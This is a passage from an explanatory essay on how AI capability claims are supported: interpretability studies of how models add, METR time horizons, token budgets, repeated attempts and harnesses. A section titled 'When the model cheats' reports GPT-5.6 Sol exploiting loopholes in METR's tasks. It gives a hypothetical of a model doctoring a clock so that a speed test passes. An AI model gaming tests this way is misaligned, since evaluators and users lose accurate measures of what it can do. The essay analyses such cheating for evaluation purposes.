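1. *Turn the numbers into angles.* Each position is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, from the next, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
2. *Add the angles.* Since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, the cosine of the total is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.97. Together they pick out 102.9°, which is position 2.
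3. *Score each possible answer.* The score is the cosine of the difference between the total and the candidate's own angle, which is 1 for the right answer and less for the others.
4. *Repeat at another frequency and add the scores.* For example, the network might multiply every angle by two.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, original angles | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
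| Score, doubled angles | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The original angles alone put 2 ahead by 0.38, and the second frequency increases the lead to 1.6. With 113 positions, the runner-up at any single frequency scores 0.998, so the lead would be tiny. The real network uses five frequencies, and each has different runners-up.

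The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, but its predictions improved slightly when they removed all the others. Its accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one part of the network with values calculated from formulas.

This is very good evidence about how the network works, but researchers hardly needed it to show that the network adds modulo 113. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest, so no untested inputs were left to make predictions about. No one can give the network larger numbers either, because it has no tokens for them.

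The finding may not carry over to other networks either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method behind networks trained on this task, but describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

### Short sums in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found something similar in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.7% of new sums right. When the model is given 15 + 93, some parts of it favour numbers near 108, while others favour even numbers or numbers ending in 8. The right answer, 108, is the number that both groups favour.

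To test this, the researchers filtered out one kind of signal at a time. Without the slowly varying signals, which give the rough size, accuracy fell to 5.9%, and the errors were typically 10, 50 or 100. Without the rapidly varying signals, which help determine the last digit, it fell to 27.1%. When they removed the rapid signals only from the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model's errors were smaller than 6. The account predicts the failures and their sizes. But the model gives its whole answer as one token, and its vocabulary has single tokens only for numbers up to 520, so the mechanism does not show how the model would add longer numbers.

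*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic with numbers up to about 1,000 without any extra training. It describes the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes those answers a little more likely. Together, many such neurons produce the answer 158 for 226 − 68.

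The researchers kept a small set of components and replaced every other component's activity with its average. The small set preserved 96% of the model's score for the right answer. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

The 96% comes only from problems that the full model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show how well the account explains mistakes. The researchers also compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong ones involved more heuristics on average, but these pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct number. That difference is too small for us to predict with much confidence which untested sums the model will get wrong. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 also doesn't help with seven-digit sums. Nikankin and colleagues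 warn that models which read one digit at a time may work differently.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. One path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a reader's notes on the work, gives the example of a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

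Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a "replacement model", which *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes as a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the original model. They tested their findings by intervening on the original. For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they suppressed the components for Texas and activated those for California.

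They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. The rule for 6 and 9 holds for numbers of any length if the model attends to the right digits. But the method takes as given which tokens the model attends to, so it doesn't explain how the model finds those digits. This may matter a lot for longer numbers, because Qwen3-0.6B did much better on them when Barman and colleagues gave it markers that lined up the digits.

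### Fourteen and a hundred and fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six places around it.

The researchers showed this by moving activity between prompts. When they moved activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and when they moved activity from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, it answered 14. The same mechanism handles days of the week, hours and ordinary sums. This evidence connects success on one task to success on another, which scores alone would not do.

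Looking at the mechanism also helps to diagnose errors. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers moved the model's internal activity from month questions it had answered wrongly into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. So on many of these questions, the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month. Someone who wants to set such errors aside as a limit on performance can cite this result as well as the errors themselves.

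Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons of that type in one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the others in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

The neurons work in groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. All of these divide 100, so the groups can't distinguish 14 from 114. In the experiments, moving activity from a question about months into an addition problem often made the model more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because months never require the hundreds place, and they suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods. In ordinary sums, something else must distinguish 14 from 114. The 28 neurons therefore explain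 a lot about small sums but can't justify a claim about large ones.

The periods also seem to reflect how we write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on base-10 addition learned to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while one trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. It would therefore be risky to infer from a mechanism for base-10 addition that a model can add in base 9.

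### Whether heuristics count as addition

Nikankin and colleagues say their models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Feucht and colleagues say a closely related model has a general mechanism for addition. They disagree less than these descriptions suggest, because both found neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns, such as whether a number is even, and that together produce the sum.

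People sometimes go further and argue that a model which uses such tricks isn't really adding. Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the "etiological strategy", which means offering a less flattering causal explanation of what a model does. They think such arguments often assume what they are supposed to prove, and that seems right here. A child who adds in columns also relies on a memorised table, and we don't conclude that she can't add. The important difference is that she can use the same table for every new column, while nobody has found a part of these models that does the same.

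So it is more useful to ask which inputs a process adds correctly than whether it is "really" addition. The studies of language models above cover only fairly short sums in small or older models, and only cases where the model answers immediately. A deployed system that writes out its working or calls a calculator reaches its answer by a different process, so a diagram of how a model answers immediately doesn't justify a claim about that system.

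### A mechanism that someone wrote

The view does better when we know the whole mechanism. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of two language models. The agent's practice problems only went up to 12 digits. In each of ten sessions, five per model, the edited model then answered all 3,000 problems correctly on a sealed test with numbers of up to 30 digits.

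A column whose digits sum to 9 passes on any carry it receives, as the tens column does in 47 + 56. According to the reports on all ten sessions, the written procedure checks for carries across a finite window of columns. Depending on the session, a run of 5 to 8 columns that each sum to 9 can cause errors.

A random test would probably miss this. With random digits, one column in ten sums to 9, so a session's 3,000 problems would contain on average only about 0.3 runs of five such columns. A run of eight would turn up in about one session in 4,000. But anyone who knows about the window can write a sum that might break the procedure, such as 4,444,444,447 + 5,555,555,556, where a carry from the units has to pass through nine columns.

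I think this is the best argument for looking at mechanisms. The perfect score is good evidence that the model correctly adds random 30-digit numbers, and the mechanism shows which unusual numbers to test before claiming more than that. A tester should still run those sums, because a description of a mechanism can be wrong too.

### What some weights could do

Some people argue from mathematical proofs about Transformers in general. Pérez and colleagues (2021) proved that Transformers are *Turing complete*, meaning they can carry out any procedure a computer can, given unlimited precision and as many steps as they need. On this argument, a Transformer can add numbers of any length, because addition is such a procedure.

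It follows that *some* choice of weights would do this. The proof doesn't establish that training finds those weights, or that any model in use has them. Barman and colleagues likewise say that the result shows models can be programmed with computable procedures, but not that they can learn to follow new rules. Similarly, a blank notebook could hold any correct proof short enough to fit, but we don't say that the notebook proves those theorems.

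*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training Mamba, a different type of network, on five-digit addition. Mamba learned to add five-digit numbers perfectly but managed little or nothing with longer ones. The same happened when it only had to copy the two numbers into a command for a calculator. Some choice of weights would surely copy six digits as well as five, but training on five-digit problems didn't produce those weights.

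Unlimited precision is also a large idealisation. Suppose a network checks 10,000 tokens by giving each a value of 1 if it is fine and 0 if it isn't, then averaging the values. One bad token lowers the average from 1 to 0.9999. A common 16-bit number format rounds that back to 1, the same result as if every token were fine.

Theorists have also proved that, on standard assumptions, Transformers with bounded precision need to write out intermediate steps to solve many problems. Addition is not one of them, because a network can work out the carries for many columns at once, as the written procedure does within its window.

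We can learn more about actual models from these limits than from Turing completeness, because a proof that no weights can solve a problem applies to every trained model that fits its assumptions. A proof that some weights can solve it doesn't show that any particular trained model can. Even with both kinds of proof, we would still have to examine the model itself to learn whether it can add numbers of a given length.

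### Which part is noise

In Nanda and colleagues' small network, a method for adding numbers using angles developed over about 8,000 passes through the data before the score on new sums jumped. The score jumped when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the method.

The researchers tracked this hidden progress by keeping the five important frequencies, deleting the rest and measuring how well the network did. But they knew which five to keep only because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen. A tester halfway through training therefore could not have used this measure to predict that the network would soon be able to add.

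*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as "noise" that hampers the general method, but they were correct for every sum in the training data. If we had wanted a network that only reproduced those sums, the memorised part would have been enough, and the angles would have been unnecessary. We call that part noise because we want the network to add, and nothing in the weights identifies that as the goal. Training removed it because the training method penalises large weights, and the method that uses angles needs smaller ones. Its errors on new sums played no role, since the network never trained on those sums.

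We can reasonably use our own standard, since we are the ones asking for sums. But if we ignore every part of a network that leads to wrong answers, the rest will add by definition, which is as circular as choosing ideal conditions to fit the answer. Partway through training, this network contained a method for adding but still did badly on new sums. We could have truthfully said that part of it added, but anyone who typed in a sum would have received the output of the whole network.

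## Crediting a model with tasks longer than those tested

Researchers can partly trace how a model adds two short numbers, but nobody can trace how one does a day's programming. People who say that a model "can do a day's work" therefore rely on scores, and the best known are METR's *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

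### From test runs to a number of hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. *Time people on the tasks.* METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
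2. *Run the model.* The model attempts each task six times in a harness that gives it tools, and a program scores the results.
3. *Fit a curve.* An S-shaped logistic curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.
4. *Find the crossing.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

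The published figure comes from this curve, so the suite need not contain any task of that length. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". This wording is easy to misread, because a model usually fails some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

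The horizon also isn't the time a model spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and at sixteen

METR (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite of 170 tasks.

A simple way to extrapolate from the first figure is to assume that the model has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes would then be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/289, which falls to 80% at about 93 minutes. This assumption doesn't fit METR's curve, which falls to 80% at 27 minutes.

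One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model can't do some tasks at all and can do others easily, its score will drop early because it fails the hard ones, then decline slowly because it can still do the easy ones even when they are long. METR's long tasks also aren't just a series of short ones. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Errors that compound from step to step, as in the Tower of Hanoi, are therefore only part of what makes its long tasks hard.

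The two published figures are enough to reconstruct the logistic curve:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* · log₂(289/*t*)))

At 27 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so *b* is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
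|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

The two columns agree at 289 minutes but differ by a factor of about 70 at 40 hours. The choice of curve also matters for short tasks. The logistic curve reaches 99% success only for tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could change them greatly.

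### What the 33% depends on

The claim that Opus 4.5 would complete a third of 16-hour tasks depends first on METR's horizon estimate being about right. METR's 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the same slope, a horizon at the bottom of that range would imply 22% success on 16-hour tasks, and one at the top would imply 54%.

The extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks of 2 minutes, though difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. A single slope fitted to all the tasks would average the flat stretch with the steeper ones. If that happened with Opus 4.5, its success rate on long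 tasks probably falls faster than the fitted curve does, which would make 33% too high.

Errors in the human times could push the figure either way. The older suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only six of them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

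METR later partly checked its estimates by expanding the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. The estimate for Opus 4.5 held up well, rising only 11% to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Other models' estimates depended a good deal on which tasks METR included. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. In March 2026, it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves.

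Finally, the 16-hour tasks would have to resemble METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates from data on real tasks inside two AI companies that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google (41 times shorter than benchmarks would suggest) and 16 minutes at OpenAI (33 times shorter).

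Part of that gap comes from which people are timed. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The exact ratios are doubtful because he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, not from METR's own runs, and adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But a gap this large is a good reason not to apply METR's figures directly to office work.

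### Where the suite runs out

In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

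Running the same five tasks more often would help only a little. If the five are a random sample of 16-hour tasks and a model can do only three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks it can do runs from about 15% to 95%, however many times it repeats them.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Mythos Preview reached the limit of the test suite only at the 50% success level, which is a low bar. At 80%, Naam gives its horizon as 4 hours, well within the range of tested tasks. Marcus is right that a buyer can learn little about reliability from a 50% horizon. But a model with an 80% horizon of 4 hours still fails about one in five tasks of that length, and the estimate rests on most of the same assumptions about how long tasks take humans and which tasks to test.

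In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) credits The Information with the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, but if it is right, the 16-hour limit came from the old test suite, and models now handle some checkable tasks far longer than it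 could measure.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR had a problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that a longer task suite would not have solved. In a post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

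The news site R&D World reports three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain partly because discarding the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

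An invented example shows how the same results can give such different scores. In ten runs of a long task, a model succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats its way to a passing score four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester discards those runs. When the curve is shallow, small differences in success rate become large differences in the horizon. At Opus 4.5's slope, an increase from 50% to 60% success is equivalent to doubling the horizon.

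More runs would make each percentage more precise but wouldn't make the three agree. They differ because they use different success conditions, which Harding and Sharadin say a tester has to choose before testing. Suppose a model is asked to make a program faster, and it alters the clock so that the program appears to finish sooner. The model succeeded if the task was to get a good score but failed if the task was to speed up the program, and we can't use a statistical method to determine which the tester meant.

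METR's usual rule is right for someone who wants the work done, because a doctored clock is no use to them. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its capability. Discarding the cheating runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's practice of counting only attempts, and gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others. That is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence. A safety tester might also want to count the cheating separately, since finding a loophole that the designers missed can take considerable skill.

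### Evidence from how a model solves easy tasks

When a model passes nearly every task, its score no longer distinguishes it from other strong models, but transcripts, the full records of how it solved the tasks, might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether transcripts can predict models' performance on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated the problem with past models. They grouped model releases into half-year periods and treated a question as easy if the three best models of the previous period had all answered it correctly. They gave each prediction method the older models' transcripts and known capability scores, but for the new models, only transcripts of correct answers to easy questions. The method then had to predict each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions.

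The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts to judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the easy questions' scores. Its typical error was therefore about half a unit on the capability scale. In the simplest model of this kind, if the true chance of answering a question were 50%, an error that size would give a prediction of about 38% or 62%.

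The baseline is weak, though, because it assumes no progress. Every new model had a perfect score on the transcripts provided, so the baseline gave each one the average capability of the previous period's models. Assuming the usual half-year's improvement would have made it a harder test. The gain from pairwise judging was also statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in maths or science.

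The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Judges given only ordinary models as references underestimated the new models' mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest statistical model, that error would turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 5–11%. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models.

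On the other hand, the method's errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best older one. It also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol. These results give some support for using the method to extrapolate, as long as new models work much like the old ones. But the researchers could check their predictions because they had harder questions, and a tester whose hardest task is already too easy can't make the same check.

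### Which sentence to write

The present tense is safest for results inside the tested range. Bengio and colleagues write that agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. The word "some" matters because models' performance varies so much from one task to another. Readers should also ask what success rate "reliably" means.

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
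|---|---|
| Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes | It succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled newcomer around five hours. |
| Its fitted value at 16 hours | If the curve keeps its shape, it would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. |
| Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" | It probably succeeds at least half the time on METR's eight-hour tasks. |
| Sol's 11.3 hours | It succeeds without cheating about half the time on tasks of roughly 11 hours. METR's doubts about the measurement belong in the same sentence. |
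| Transcripts of easy coding tasks | It would probably do better on harder coding tasks than the models whose transcripts looked weaker. |

According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not imply that a model can do a day's work, so the sentence about Mythos Preview does not support that claim. An employee's day draws on knowledge of the project and usually involves other people, and much of it has no automatic test of success.

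## Larger budgets, repeated attempts and better harnesses

A model's score on a long task depends partly on how many tokens it may use, how many times it may try, and what software surrounds it. Testers can therefore raise the score without changing the weights. Sometimes the higher score shows what the model could do all along, as when the adding model finished three sums under a doubled length limit. At other times the new conditions help produce the answer, and the score measures a larger system that includes the model.

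### How much a larger budget helps

The broadest evidence on budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

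Each model ran each task ten times on the main benchmarks and five times on the cybersecurity tests, with a limit of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with its own summary, a technique called compaction. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if three in a row meant the same thing.

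The table compares average scores at the full budget with those at the largest budget testers commonly allow. A curve counts as flat here if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at its end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Curves at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Flat for most models |
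| FrontierMath, 12 problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| TerminalBench, 86 command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Rising for all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 100 programming tasks | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench, 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Flat for all six, from before 16,000 tokens |
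| Capture the flag, 71 hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | Rising for all ten |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | Rising for three of five |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and a gain of 11.7 points on 12 problems is less than one and a half problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small, but its budget grew by only about a third. That is roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, compared with 12 for FrontierMath and 6 for Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench scores might rise much more with a much larger budget, whereas HealthBench scores barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

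A model's score can stop rising with a larger token budget for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Scores can also level off because the harness gives the model no good way to use more tokens, so the researchers don't rule out that extra computation could help with HealthBench.

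When models knew whether their answers were right, 31.0% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer, and 0.3% because it had used up its token budget. On TerminalBench the figures were 21.0% and 13.2%. A defender who blames failures on a lack of tokens therefore has some support on TerminalBench but almost none on SWE-Bench Pro.

Small budgets can also hide differences between models. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where the researchers could compare them and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A test with a small budget may therefore miss much of what a newer model has gained, including tasks it can do only by using many tokens.

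### Being told that an answer is wrong

On the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran each model ten times on each task. In five runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended once it gave a correct one. In the other five, it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". The cybersecurity tests always included feedback.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 50% with feedback and 33% without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

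Users of a deployed system often can't provide this feedback. Someone who asks an expert question usually doesn't know the answer, so she can't tell the model to try again when it is wrong. A programmer, though, can run some tests, and an attacker can find out whether a stolen password works. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback realistic when answers can be checked, as with code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. So feedback helped most on a benchmark of questions for which users are unlikely to have it.

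Even the runs without feedback slightly overstate the models' performance. The researchers gave credit if any submission was right, even one the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who waits for the final answer will get results closer to these lower scores. In a small trial, though, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

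### One success in a hundred attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the model has about a 99.4% chance of producing at least one right answer. But on average, 95 of the 100 answers will be wrong. Someone who picks one at random will be right 5% of the time, the same as if she had asked once.

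To benefit from the other attempts, she needs a very accurate way to pick out a success. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts a right answer on 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of attempts and a wrong one on 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 98% of the accepted answers would be right.

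Choosing the most common answer doesn't require a checker, but it works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. For example, if a model usually drops the carry in 47 + 56, this method will choose 93 instead of 103.

The formula also assumes that every task has the same 5% chance of being solved on each attempt. If a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, its score will still be 5% after 100 attempts. Real models fall between these extremes, so testers have to measure the gain from repeated attempts.

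McFadyen and colleagues did this by dividing one run's total budget among ten shorter runs and counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The 61% on Humanity's Last Exam is how often at least one of the ten runs gave a right answer, and a user would still have to identify a right answer among the ten.

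Even with a perfect checker, it is unclear how much credit the model deserves. The sum of two two-digit numbers is between 20 and 198, so a program that guesses at random among those 179 answers has a 43% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries. UNIFORM, the program that picks random tokens, would also eventually produce the right answer. The simplest perfect checker for addition is a calculator, which makes the model unnecessary.

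Anyone can check a proposed pair of prime factors of a large number with a single multiplication, but finding the pair may take an enormous search. If a model found it in 100 tries, the success would be due mostly to the model rather than the checker. To judge the model's contribution, a tester can compare its results with those of a random guesser given the same checker and number of tries.

### What the harness adds

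ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for the same model in two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
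|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and compacts the record when it gets long. The best run in the provider's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

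A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move without its earlier plans.

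OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results. The two settings only keep the model from losing what it has already worked out, and give it no information about the games. A person who lost her memory after every move would probably do badly too, so the 99.9% is good evidence about the model's own ability.

The 62.7% is still the right figure for comparing Astra with models tested in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

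In a third harness, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such help. This seems fair for comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote these programs itself, so they are also evidence of what it can do.

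The Tower of Hanoi system that made over a million correct moves had more outside help. In 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab used a small OpenAI model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked the model for one move at a time, and each request contained the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. A program repeated each request until one answer had appeared a fixed number of times more than any other.

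Voting can make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable. Take the worst case, in which all of a model's errors on a move are the same wrong move. If it is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ).

With *p* = 99% and *k* = 3, that is about one in a million. The chance of finishing the 20-disc puzzle without an error is then roughly one in three. With *p* = 99.9%, it is about 99.9%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero in both cases.

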